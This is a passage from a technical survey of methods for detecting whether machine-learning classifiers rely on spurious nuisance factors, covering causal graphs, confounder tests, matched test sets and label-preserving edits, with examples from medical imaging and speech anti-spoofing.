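- For helpful reviews with confounding, the path is C → Y ← common cause → A. Y is a collider here, so the path is closed until someone holds Y fixed.
- For helpful reviews with selection, the path is C → Y → selection ← A. The dataset already conditions on selection, which opens the path, and holding Y fixed closes it again.

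The selection case requires the association to be purely spurious. Otherwise, A might affect the label through, for example, the length of the review, and holding Y fixed would open the path C → Y ← length ← A. If features cause the label and the data have both confounding and selection, the theorem gives no comparison.

### Two examples with a model that uses only the core feature

Let C, A and Y each be 0 or 1, and let the score equal C. The model is invariant to A by construction, so any gap between the groups comes from the data.

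In the first dataset, the label causes the features. C always equals Y, the two classes are equally common, and A agrees with Y 80% of the time. Among inputs with A = 1, 80% have Y = 1 and therefore a score of 1, compared with 20% of inputs with A = 0.

In the second dataset, C and A are independent fair coins, and Y = 1 if at least one of them is 1. For instance, C might indicate whether a review is informative, A whether it is positive, and Y whether shoppers vote for it. Three equally likely combinations of (C, A) give Y = 1: (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). So among examples with Y = 1, C is 1 half the time when A = 1 and always when A = 0.

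| Dataset | Inputs compared | Mean score, A = 1 | Mean score, A = 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes features | All | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Label causes features | Y = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Label causes features | Y = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features cause label | All | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Features cause label | Y = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Features cause label | Y = 0 | no inputs | 0 | undefined |

The gap of −0.5 comes from conditioning on a common effect. A helpful review that is not positive must be informative, because nothing else could explain its votes. If a helpful review is positive, we can't learn anything from its votes about whether it is also informative. So C and A are negatively related among helpful reviews, even though they are unrelated among all reviews. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

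Here A is a cause of the label, but it doesn't have to be. Suppose shoppers vote for a review if it is informative or the product is a book, and reviews are positive exactly when the product is a book. Sentiment now has no effect on the votes, yet all the numbers stay the same. If shoppers vote only for informative reviews of books, the gap of −0.5 appears among the unhelpful reviews instead.

This matters for screening cues, as in *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers. *UNMASK* tests whether the model predicts a cue's usual label more often on texts that contain the cue but whose true label contradicts it than on texts without the cue. It drops any cue that fails this test before generating edited texts. With data like the informative book reviews, a negative gap from the common effect could cancel a real positive effect, and the screen would drop a cue that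 the model relies on.

Reweighting the first dataset is an alternative to splitting it by label. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) study images produced jointly by an object and its background. They weight each example by P(Y)P(A)/P(Y, A), which makes the label Y and the nuisance factor A independent in the weighted data. In the first dataset, inputs on which A and Y agree get a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, and the others get 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. The weighted mean score is then 0.5 for both values of A, so the overall gap is zero. This method doesn't work for the second dataset, which has no inputs with Y = 0 and A = 1. *DISCO* (2025) treats overlap, meaning that every combination of Y and A occurs, as a requirement for any method that removes bias using observational data alone.

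Selecting inputs by whether the model got them right can cause a similar problem. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) examines tests of whether a language model's answer follows from its written reasoning. In these tests, an investigator intervenes on the reasoning and records whether the answer changes appropriately. Some published analyses use only the problems the model originally answered correctly. Pan and Pan show that this restriction shifts the measured rate of appropriate changes by the covariance between changing appropriately and being originally correct, divided by the model's accuracy. For GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems, the shift was 7.4 percentage points.

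Sound reasoning and a shortcut can both produce a correct answer, making it a common effect of the two, but Pan and Pan's detector found no shortcuts in these runs. Differences in the number of operations per problem accounted for 42.8% of the shift, and the rest is unexplained. The experiment therefore shows that selecting on an outcome changes the result, but it does not establish that a common effect caused the change.

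### Holding the label fixed and leaving it unchanged

"Keeping the label constant" can mean two things. In an observational comparison, the investigator selects different inputs that share a label. In a label-preserving edit, the investigator changes the nuisance factor in one input without changing its label, which involves no selection.

In the version where shoppers vote for any book review, an uninformative, positive review of a book has C = 0, A = 1 and Y = 1. Rewriting it in a negative tone changes A to 0, but the product is still a book, so Y stays at 1. C and the score also stay at 0. Every such edit gives a difference of zero, whereas comparing different helpful reviews gives −0.5.

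If sentiment affects the votes, some edits will change the label, and the investigator may discard them. Doing so changes which inputs contribute to the average, which can make the result less representative. It doesn't create a gap for a model that ignores sentiment, because each remaining difference still compares an input with its own edited version.

### Why passing the test does not prove invariance

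If the assumed graph is correct and a score violates the independence that the graph implies, the model is not invariant. However, a model can satisfy the independence without being invariant because, as Veitch and colleagues point out, invariance concerns individual inputs, while the theorem concerns distributions. A variable missing from the graph or values of A that never occur in the data can also hide an effect.

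*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an extreme case. Let A be a fair coin, and let the output be 1 if A differs from a second, unrecorded fair coin. The output is 1 half the time whatever the value of A, so it passes the test, even though changing A always changes the output. The paper proves that no set of independences limits how often a binary output changes. Assigning A at random and comparing the groups would also miss the effect here, but editing individual inputs would reveal it.

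Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, makes the same point about fairness, where A is a protected attribute such as sex. The fairness literature calls the overall independence, s ⊥ A, demographic parity. A 2023 paper by Rosenblatt and Witter argued that demographic parity is equivalent to counterfactual invariance, and Silva responded with a counterexample. His predictor takes a normally distributed measurement, subtracts the mean of the person's group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Both groups then have the same distribution of outputs. But a person who is above average in one group might have been below average had they belonged to the other, and we can't tell from the data.

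In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) do obtain an equivalence by assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence comes from the structure of the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel. The example with two coins violates this assumption. Faithfulness is less plausible for a model trained with a penalty for failing the test than for one not tuned to pass it, because training may reduce the penalty by making effects cancel.

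The conditional mean difference is an even weaker test because it compares only averages. If the score is always 0.5 when A = 0, and is 0 or 1 equally often when A = 1, the means are equal but the distributions differ. The whole distributions are therefore worth comparing too.

### What happens when the comparison does not match the graph

Veitch and colleagues tested the theorem by training text classifiers with a penalty on either the overall or the within-label difference between distributions. In one experiment, they added meaningless suffixes to common words in clothing reviews and made the suffixes correlate with the rating. This is an anti-causal task, so the within-label penalty is the right one. Swapping the suffixes changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels with the within-label penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the overall penalty. Strong overall penalties also greatly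 reduced accuracy. In another anti-causal task, predicting whether a product was clothing, the overall penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives.

Anthis and Veitch extended the theorem to other kinds of bias in data. If the labels contain errors, such as when race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether someone commits it, an invariant predictor shows no overall gap. If inclusion in the dataset depends on A and the features, neither of the usual comparisons works. The investigator should instead take inputs with the same prediction and compare how often the true label is 1 across values of A. Anthis and Veitch simulated three kinds of bias in a dataset of incomes and built a predictor that should be invariant in each case.

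| Source of the bias | Overall gap | Within-label gap | Gap in true labels at the same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label errors | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection by label and A | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection by features and A | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, only the comparison that matches the graph is close to zero. Someone who always used the within-label gap would have wrongly suspected the predictor in two of the three cases.

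*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) proves that no single independence of this kind is valid for all the graphs it considers. It also shows that other variables may need to be held fixed along with the label. In photographs of toys where the lighting depended on the type of toy, accuracy under new conditions was 72.7% with a penalty on the overall difference, 79.7% with a within-label penalty, and 85.4% when the comparison was between images with the same label and from the same data source. Holding the source fixed helped because the sources contained different toys.

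Lesion size caused a similar problem in the pen-mark example, because it linked the marks to the core features even among lesions with the same label. Veitch and colleagues exclude such links and call this the main limitation of their work. Fawkes and Evans give a more general rule, which is that an invariant score is independent of A once we hold a valid adjustment set fixed. A valid adjustment set is a set of variables that blocks every non-causal path between A and the score and includes nothing on the causal paths from A to the score or affected by them. For the lesions, that set would contain both the label and the size.

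Training a model to satisfy the right independence condition may not help much in practice. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied text from several sources, where the link between source and label reversed between training and testing. Averaged over three datasets, accuracy in the worst-performing combination of label and source was 0.57 with ordinary training, 0.58 with a penalty on differences between sources, and 0.56 with a method that compares sources within each label. Discarding examples until label and source were unrelated raised it to 0.65.

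### Whether informative features are the ones to worry about

The theorem assumes that the investigator already knows which factor is a nuisance. Gardner et al. (2021) proposed that every correlation between a single word and the label in a language task is spurious, because the rest of the sentence can always change what the word implies. Eisenstein (2022) tests this proposal in *Informativeness and Invariance* on an artificial grammar for restaurant reviews. Each sentence has a subject ("the pizza"), a verb phrase ("was" or "was not") and a description ("too greasy"). Only the verb phrase and the description determine the sentiment.

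The grammar produces positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and the other two combinations with probability (1 − α)/4 each. If α = 0.6, pizza reviews are positive 80% of the time. The word "pizza" then helps predict the label, although replacing it with "sushi" never changes the sentiment.

A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose that half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation. "Delicious" then appears equally often in both classes, as in "was delicious" and "wasn't delicious", and so does "wasn't". Neither word is informative by itself, but changing either one reverses the sentiment. A list of words that correlate with the label would therefore include "pizza", which is worth investigating, and omit two words that a good model has to use.

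Eisenstein concludes that a feature must correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but that correlation alone is not enough, and that identifying harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, similarly distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as negation. Invariance is the right standard only for the irrelevant features.

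### Choosing a comparison when the graph is uncertain

1. Find out how the labels came about. If a biopsy determined whether a lesion is malignant, the disease shaped both the label and the photograph, and the task is anti-causal. If a dermatologist labelled the photograph by looking at it, the image caused the label, and a pen mark may have influenced it. For text, Eisenstein notes that the direction is often debatable, because the writer may have had the label in mind or an annotator may have inferred it from the text. For fake speech it is clear, since the label determines how the recording came about.
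2. List the ways in which the nuisance factor and the label could have become associated, including common causes, selection and errors in the labels. Tan and colleagues recommend drawing the graph before collecting any data, because there are few good remedies afterwards for a common cause that nobody recorded.
3. Look for anything that links the nuisance factor to the core features other than through the label, such as lesion size or data source, and hold it fixed too.
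4. Choose the comparison that the graph implies before looking at the results. For a within-label comparison, check for overlap in each class.
5. If both the overall and the within-label comparison remain plausible, calculate both. A gap in both is evidence of reliance under either graph, provided that step 3 missed nothing and the data do not combine confounding with selection in a causal task. If only one shows a gap, the conclusion depends on the graph, and the investigator needs to edit the inputs to settle it. If neither shows a gap, the data give no sign of reliance, but effects may still be cancelling out.

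## Comparing groups in data as they are

An observational comparison requires a trained classifier's scores, the true labels, and the value of a suspected nuisance factor for each test input. It is the easiest way to look for a shortcut because nobody has to edit an input or retrain a model. The investigator lists the factors that might matter and checks which ones predict the label. The investigator then examines how the scores vary with those factors, either among inputs with the same label or among all inputs, depending on the causal graph.

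### Listing candidate factors

The obvious groups to compare first are those defined by metadata. A speech dataset may record each speaker's gender, language, microphone and codec, and a medical dataset may record the hospital, scanner and date. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) ranks such attributes by utility, which measures how much an attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which measures how well a model can infer the attribute from the input. A shortcut needs both, since a model can't exploit an attribute that leaves no trace in the input and gains nothing from one that is unrelated to the label.

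They applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with malignancy as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

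The year and the image dimensions rank highest, even though the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. The researchers suggest that these attributes are proxies for the camera or the clinic. Skin colour is fairly easy to detect but carries no information about malignancy in this dataset, so learning it as a shortcut would not help a model here.

One candidate shortcut can also be a proxy for another. In a second dataset, of stigmatising language in medical notes, the clinical specialty predicted the label better than the patient's race or sex did in two of three tasks. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that had learned to recognise the specialty would also give different average scores by sex and race. Missing values are candidates too, because doctors decide which tests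 to order based on the patient's condition. In intensive-care records, a missing temperature reading was among the attributes that models could detect most easily.

Like any check of the dataset alone, this audit can only suggest which factors to test, and it misses any factor that nobody recorded.

### Measuring factors that the metadata leave out

Few speech datasets list the length of each silence, but software can measure it. Rubio and colleagues used a program that detects speech to compute eleven acoustic descriptors of every recording. For each descriptor, they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its distributions in genuine and fake recordings. This divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

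In ASVspoof 2019, the non-speech descriptors separated the classes strongly in both the training and the evaluation data. In ASVspoof 5, a later edition of the benchmark, the separation nearly vanished in the evaluation data because the organisers had trimmed the non-speech and equalised the loudness there, but not in the training data. Adding the ASVspoof 5 training recordings to the older ones therefore increased the difference in non-speech between the classes, rather than diluting it as a developer might have hoped.

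The divergence in leading non-speech also varied greatly between attacks, the field's word for the individual synthesis systems that produced the fakes. Leading non-speech alone would be enough to recognise several of them. An average over all fakes hides this, so the check is worth repeating for each attack.

### The nuisance classifier

Sahidullah and colleagues check whether a factor predicts the label by training a small classifier on the measured factor and nothing else. They call it a nuisance classifier. Let w be the measurement, such as the signal-to-noise ratio or the proportion of the recording without speech. The nuisance classifier's score is the log-likelihood ratio

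ℓ = log p(w | genuine) − log p(w | fake)

A Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves, is fitted to the training recordings of each class to estimate its density. The classifier's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the genuine-speech density to the other class's density. A score of zero means the measurement is equally typical of both classes, and a score of 0.69 means it is twice as typical of genuine speech. A dataset's designer wants this classifier to do no better than chance, which is an equal error rate (EER) of 50%.

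The ratio is more useful than the raw measurement in later analysis. If fakes tend to be either very noisy or very clean, with genuine recordings in between, a straight line relating the detector's score to the noise level could be flat even if the detector had learned this pattern. The ratio is low at both extremes and high in the middle, so it follows the pattern a model would benefit from learning during training.

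For the original ASVspoof 2019 data, Sahidullah and colleagues report that the classes differ in mean ℓ by 1.430 for signal-to-noise ratio and 0.256 for the proportion of non-speech, and they conclude that signal-to-noise ratio has the more pronounced impact. However, their measured EER is lower for non-speech (20.45%) than for signal-to-noise ratio (34.14%), so non-speech separates the classes better.

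The reason is that a difference in means says little without the spread around each mean. Suppose ℓ is normally distributed in both classes with the same standard deviation σ, and the means are d apart. The threshold with equal error rates lies halfway between the means, at a distance of d/2 from each. The share of either class on the wrong side is then

EER = Φ(−d / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Sahidullah and colleagues give the formula as Φ(−d/2), which is correct only if σ is 1. They do report the spreads, as 1.739 for signal-to-noise ratio and 0.162 for non-speech, and label them as variances. Putting the numbers into the formula in three ways gives the following results.

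| | Signal-to-noise ratio | Non-speech |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean ℓ | 1.430 | 0.256 |
| EER if σ = 1 | 23.7% | 44.9% |
| EER if the reported spread is a variance | 29.4% | 37.5% |
| EER if the reported spread is a standard deviation | 34.0% | 21.5% |
| Measured EER | 34.14% | 20.45% |

Reading the spreads as standard deviations is the only interpretation that comes close to the measured EERs for both factors, so the published label is probably a mistake. If the spreads were variances, dividing by σ would not reverse the order, and the distributions would have to be far from normal to explain the measured EERs.

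The results also depend on what is measured. On the same benchmark, Müller and colleagues' network predicted the class better from the duration of the leading silence than this classifier does from the overall proportion of non-speech. Rubio and colleagues' descriptors of signal quality barely differed between the classes, whereas Sahidullah and colleagues' estimate of signal-to-noise ratio predicts the class to some extent. Software that estimates noise may also respond to faint artefacts of synthesis, in which case its estimate of the supposed nuisance factor would partly measure a core feature.

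### Matching the test cases

Once a factor is known to predict the label, the investigator has to find out how the model's scores relate to it. Stratifying means dividing the inputs of one class into groups by the factor and comparing the groups' mean scores, as with the large and small lesions. This becomes impractical with many factors, because most groups end up nearly empty. Matching works better with many factors. The investigator selects test inputs so that the two classes have similar distributions of all the recorded factors, then checks whether the model can still tell the classes apart.

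Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, did this for a neural network trained on 17,587 hip X-rays. Neural networks could also predict from the X-rays all 19 of the other variables they tried, including the scanner model, almost without error. The study measures performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen image with a fracture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

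| Test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All test images | 0.78 |
| Fractures and randomly chosen controls | 0.77 |
| Controls matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Controls matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Controls matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The patient variables included body mass index, pain and whether the patient had recently fallen. The hospital variables included the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The random controls show that the smaller test set, with its much higher share of fractures, did not cause the decline. A model that recognised broken bones should have performed better than chance in the last row, since only the fracture images show a broken bone. The tested model's AUC there was indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58.

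This is strong evidence against the model, but it doesn't show which variable is responsible, because the researchers matched on many at once. Matching also changes which hips without fractures are in the test. Patients whose circumstances resemble those of fracture patients may have other hip problems, which would make their X-rays harder to classify even for a model that didn't use shortcuts.

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the procedure with a fracture detector from another research group, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That dataset had fewer variables to match on, so the result shows only that the detector did not rely on those variables.

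### Regression with mixed effects

Regression keeps all the data and estimates how much the score changes with the factor when the label is held fixed. Sahidullah and colleagues use a linear mixed-effects model, which for a measured nuisance factor takes the form

s = μ + d·y + β·ℓ + b + ε

Here s is the detector's score and y is 1 for genuine speech and 0 for fakes. The intercept μ is the mean score of fakes with ℓ = 0, and d is the gap between the classes at the same ℓ. The coefficient β gives the change in score for each unit of ℓ among recordings of the same class. These are fixed effects, meaning that they are the same for all recordings. The random effect b is an offset shared by recordings that belong together, such as those of one speaker, and ε is whatever remains. (The same framework serves for their experiments with altered training data, where variables describing the alterations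 replace ℓ.)

The offset matters because recordings of the same speaker tend to have similar scores. If 1,000 recordings come from ten people, treating them as independent can make a chance difference between speakers look like a well-established effect of noise. The model estimates how much the speakers vary and widens the uncertainty accordingly.

Fakes can also be grouped by attack, which raises a more serious problem. Suppose one synthesiser produces short silences and obvious artefacts, while another produces long silences and subtle artefacts. Among fakes, recordings with shorter silences would get lower scores even from a detector that ignored silence. Comparing recordings from the same synthesiser removes this source of error. A random effect for the attack removes only part of it, because the standard model assumes that the offsets are unrelated to ℓ. Giving each synthesiser its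 own fixed coefficient removes all the average differences between them.

A linear model describes a neural network's scores only crudely. Sahidullah and colleagues defend it by arguing that people have to be able to understand the explanation, and they report how well it fits. Even when a variable's coefficient is near zero, the score may rise with that variable in one range and fall in another.

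### Speaker verification

Sahidullah and colleagues also studied speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. They used only observational comparisons because they considered it infeasible to intervene on the recording session, gender or country.

Their system, a neural network called ECAPA, represents each recording as a list of numbers and scores a pair of recordings by how similar their lists are. They trained it on VoxCeleb 2, a collection of celebrities' voices from YouTube, and tested it on about 290,000 same-speaker pairs and the same number of different-speaker pairs from VoxCeleb 1. They used the same system throughout and changed only the choice of test pairs.

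| Different-speaker pairs have | EER, same-speaker pairs from one recording | EER, same-speaker pairs from different recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Different gender and country | 0.11% | 0.69% |
| Different gender, same country | 0.13% | 0.83% |
| Same gender, different country | 0.24% | 1.59% |
| Same gender and country | 0.39% | 2.63% |

The EER is about 24 times as high in the hardest test as in the easiest. If the two recordings in each same-speaker pair come from the same video, a system can do well by recognising the room or the microphone. If every different-speaker pair consists of a man and a woman, it only has to tell men from women. Evaluations by the US standards agency NIST have long guarded against these shortcuts, often by requiring different telephones or codecs in same-speaker pairs and leaving out different-speaker pairs of mixed gender.

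Sahidullah and colleagues want scientific claims about recognising voices to rest on a deliberately pessimistic test, since extra cues, such as a difference in gender or a customer's usual phone, may be absent elsewhere. Developers sometimes object that a deployed system will encounter impostors of another gender and customers who always use the same phone. Sahidullah and colleagues accept that including such cases may be appropriate when testing a product for a particular use.

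They then fitted a mixed-effects model to the scores, with an offset for each speaker.

| Term | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Mean score, different speakers with nothing in common | 0.008 |
| Same speaker | 0.534 |
| Same recording | 0.171 |
| Same gender | 0.009 |
| Same country | 0.011 |
| Standard deviation between speakers | 0.033 |
| Remaining standard deviation | 0.106 |

Of the three data-related factors, sharing a recording has by far the largest coefficient. Two clips of one person score 0.171 higher on average if they come from the same video, nearly a third of the effect of being the same person. The estimate comes entirely from same-speaker pairs, because the test contains no different-speaker pairs from a shared recording. It therefore doesn't measure how often the system would confuse two guests on the same talk show.

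Two clips from the same recording also share other things besides the microphone. The speaker is the same age in both, probably in the same mood and state of health, and often talking about the same subject. People's voices may vary less within one sitting than between sittings, in which case even a system that used only the voice would give these pairs higher scores. The coefficient combines all of these differences. Separating them would take additional data, such as one conversation recorded on several microphones at once.

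The coefficients for gender and country are harder to interpret as reliance on a nuisance factor. Gender affects pitch and other qualities of the voice, so a good system should find a man and a woman easier to tell apart than two men. Even with an ideal system, EER would increase when both speakers in each pair have the same gender, because the test is harder.

The small size of these coefficients is also misleading. Sahidullah and colleagues describe gender and country as having similar effects, but the coefficients of 0.009 and 0.011 support this only for the average score. When the same-speaker pairs come from different recordings and the different-speaker pairs come from different countries, matching the gender of the different-speaker pairs raises the EER from 0.69% to 1.59%. If the scores were normally distributed with the estimated standard deviations, the gender coefficient would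 imply an increase only from about 0.6% to 0.7%. The EER depends on the few different-speaker pairs with unusually high scores, and matching the gender probably makes such scores more common while barely changing the average.

### Testing whether predictions depend on a confounder

A regression coefficient captures only the kind of relationship that the regression model allows for. A broader test checks whether the scores are independent of the factor given the label. Most of the literature on such tests comes from medicine, where the factor is called a confounder because variables such as age often affect both the disease and the measurements.

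*Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues, 2019) considers classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from a smartphone's motion sensor. Age raises the risk of the disease and also slows walking. Enrolment also introduces selection bias, because young people are more comfortable with the technology and patients are more motivated to take part.

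*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) describes an earlier method, which shuffles the labels among people at the same level of the confounder, such as the same age group. Shuffling destroys the direct link between disease and walking but preserves the link through age. If the classifier does better with the true labels than with shuffled ones, it has learned something about the disease. Chaibub Neto and colleagues show that its performance on shuffled labels does not correctly measure the contribution of age.

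Assume linear effects and variables scaled to a variance of 1. Let a be the effect of age on walking, b the effect of age on disease, and c the effect of disease on walking. Age contributes ab to the covariance between disease and walking, but the average covariance after shuffling is ab + cb². If age has no direct effect on walking (a = 0) and the other two effects are 0.5, shuffling gives 0.125 when age's actual contribution is zero. This happens because older people walk differently when more of them have the disease, and the shuffled labels are still correlated with age.

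Their alternative is to work out which variables should be independent under each causal graph and then test for this in the data.

| Situation | Confounder and label | Score and label, given the confounder | Score and confounder, given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding, no successful adjustment | Dependent | Dependent | Dependent |
| The confounder is the only link between features and label | Dependent | Independent | Dependent |
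| Adjusting the features has worked | Dependent | Dependent | Independent |
| Matching or weighting has worked | Independent | Dependent | Dependent |

Researchers tried matching and weighting on data from 796 people with Parkinson's disease and 3,148 without it. With no adjustment, every pair of variables was dependent. Matching by age produced the expected pattern. Weighting seemed to work when they tested for steadily rising or falling relationships, but they still found a link between age and disease with a more general test.

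One failed adjustment subtracted from each feature the part that a linear regression on age could predict. The classifier's AUC rose, but the subtraction had strengthened a non-linear relationship between some features and age. The four least important features before the adjustment became the four most important after it.

These conclusions require faithfulness as well as a correct causal graph.

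### The partial confounder test

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) focuses on the last column of the table. It presents a partial confounder test, whose null hypothesis is that the predictions are independent of the confounder given the label. The test needs only the predictions, the true labels and the confounder.

1. Estimate the distribution of the confounder for each value of the label.
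2. Shuffle the confounder's values among the inputs, favouring arrangements that are plausible under that distribution. The shuffled values keep their relationship with the label but lose any further relationship with the predictions.
3. Calculate R², the share of variance explained, between the predictions and the real confounder, and again for each of about 1,000 shuffled versions.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffled versions with an R² at least as high as the real one.

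*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the shuffling procedure and proved that its rate of false alarms can exceed the nominal level only to the extent that the estimated distribution is wrong. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable for continuous variables. Spisak cites a theorem by Shah and Peters that no test can limit false alarms for every possible distribution and still have useful power to detect dependence. Spisak's version makes assumptions about the confounder and the label, but not about the predictions, whose distribution is often irregular. With only two classes, an investigator can avoid estimating a distribution by shuffling the confounder separately within each class, provided that the inputs are independent of one another.

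In simulations with 1,000 inputs, the test detected a confounder at least 94% of the time when it explained about 4% of the variance in the predictions. With 100 inputs, the confounder had to explain about 12% of the variance for the test to detect it 75% to 98% of the time. The false alarm rate stayed at the intended level except when the distributions were extremely skewed.

Spisak then tested models that predict intelligence scores or an autism diagnosis from brain scans. He also tried two corrections: regressing the confounder out of each feature, and ComBat, a method for removing differences between batches of data.

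| Prediction and confounder | R², predictions and confounder | R², predictions and truth | p, uncorrected | p, regression | p, ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, scan date | 0.071 | 0.095 | <0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Intelligence, age | 0.034 | 0.095 | <0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Autism, imaging centre | 0.169 | 0.126 | <0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.009 |
| Autism, head movement | 0.111 | 0.126 | <0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

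The two R² columns describe the uncorrected models. The autism model's predictions were more closely related to the imaging centre than to the diagnosis, and ComBat did not fully remove the association with the centre.

The p-value of 1.0 after regression suggests that the correction removed too much, although Spisak treats the high p-values as a sign that it worked. A p-value of 1.0 means that every shuffled version of the confounder was at least as strongly related to the predictions as the real one. Scan date is associated with intelligence in this dataset, so even an unbiased model's predictions should vary slightly with it. Regression reduced the association between the predictions and scan date to zero.

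Spisak's full confounder test checks whether the predictions depend on the label once the confounder is known. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* applies the full and partial tests to UK Biobank data and explains how to interpret them. A low p-value in the partial test indicates that the predictions are associated with the confounder beyond what the label explains. A low p-value in the full test is favorable, because it indicates that the confounder does not entirely drive the model. Badgeley and colleagues' matched test sets check for much the same thing as the full test, and their hip-fracture model failed on them.

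The two medical approaches define success differently. Chaibub Neto and colleagues expect scores to vary with age within each class even after matching by age, since older people still walk more slowly. They regard the classifier as unconfounded because age no longer predicts the label. Spisak's partial test would flag the same classifier. Its scores may still rely on signs of age, but it did not learn that reliance from a correlation between age and disease in the matched training data.

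Because the partial test holds the label fixed, it suits only some causal graphs. For example, performance on an intelligence test may be a common effect of brain connectivity and age, and a model that used only connectivity could then fail the partial test. For autism, symptom severity could cause the same problem as lesion size did with the pen marks if some centres recruited patients with more pronounced symptoms than others.

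## Changing the nuisance in test inputs while keeping the label

Lesion size, symptom severity and differences between synthesisers all distort observational comparisons because the groups contain different inputs. An investigator who instead edits the nuisance factor in an input and scores it again is comparing two versions of the same input. Everything the edit doesn't change stays the same, including properties that nobody recorded.

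### Scoring each input twice

1. Choose test inputs from every class and compute the score s(x) of each.
2. Make an edited version x′ in which only the nuisance factor differs, and confirm that the true label still applies.
3. Compute s(x′) and the difference d = s(x′) − s(x).
4. Average the differences separately for each class.

In the pen-mark example where a mark adds 0.10 to every score, the average paired difference is 0.10 for any mixture of large and small lesions, whereas comparing marked with unmarked lesions gave 0.22. Pairing also usually makes the estimate more precise, because most of the variation between lesions cancels out, if the standard error is calculated from the paired differences rather than as if the scores came from two separate groups.

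### Choosing what to change

An investigator can add the factor to inputs that lack it or remove it from inputs that have it. Adding is usually easier, because removal means reconstructing what was underneath, such as the skin under the ink. The two results can differ because they measure the effect on different groups of inputs. Doing both is worthwhile where possible, because if the model relies on the factor, the two edits should normally move the average score in opposite directions. If both raise the score, the editing process is a likely cause.

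The edit can be applied to one class or both. Editing only the fakes, as Rubio and colleagues did when they added non-speech, shows how much damage the factor could do if it appeared only in fakes, but not how the scores of genuine recordings would change. If an edit to both classes raises every score by the same amount, many predictions may cross a fixed threshold even though the AUC stays the same, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Editing both classes and reporting the change in score for each avoids both problems.

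Testing a factor at several strengths guards against choosing one that is too weak to matter or too strong to be realistic. It also helps when the factor is more visible in some groups than in others. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) added four purple dots, each with a radius of 30 pixels and all of exactly the same colour, to synthetic images of light and dark skin, and measured the mean change in the log-probability that a model gave to malignancy. Purple stands out less on dark skin, so a smaller effect there could mean that the model relies less on the dots or that it detects them less well. Repeating the test at several levels of contrast would help to separate these explanations.

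### Ways of making the edit

| Method | Example | Why the label should stay the same | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing the object again | Drawing on the skin around a mole | It is the same mole | Focus, angle, lighting |
| Signal processing | Adding silence to a recording, pasting a ruler onto a photograph | The edit does not touch the core features | Anything the edit covers or cuts off |
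| Human rewriting | Changing one aspect of a restaurant review | The writer understands the text, and other readers check it | Length and style |
| Language-model rewriting | Removing a negation from a sentence | Another model or a person checks it | Wording, emphasis, other patterns |
| Image generation | Erasing a pacemaker from an X-ray | The software limits where the image can change | Texture, signs of disease |

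Photographing the object again gives the best assurance that the label hasn't changed, but it requires access to the object. Signal processing is the easiest method to repeat exactly. It works well for factors that are separate from the core features, such as a ruler at the edge of a photograph, but poorly for factors mixed in with them. Rewriting and image generation can handle these harder cases, but someone then has to check whether the label is still correct.

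Human rewriting can be very reliable. For the restaurant reviews in CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues had five crowdworkers rate every text, and in 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the targeted aspect had changed as intended. The edits were often extensive. On a scale where 0 means no change, the distribution of edit sizes peaked at around 0.28 and 0.77.

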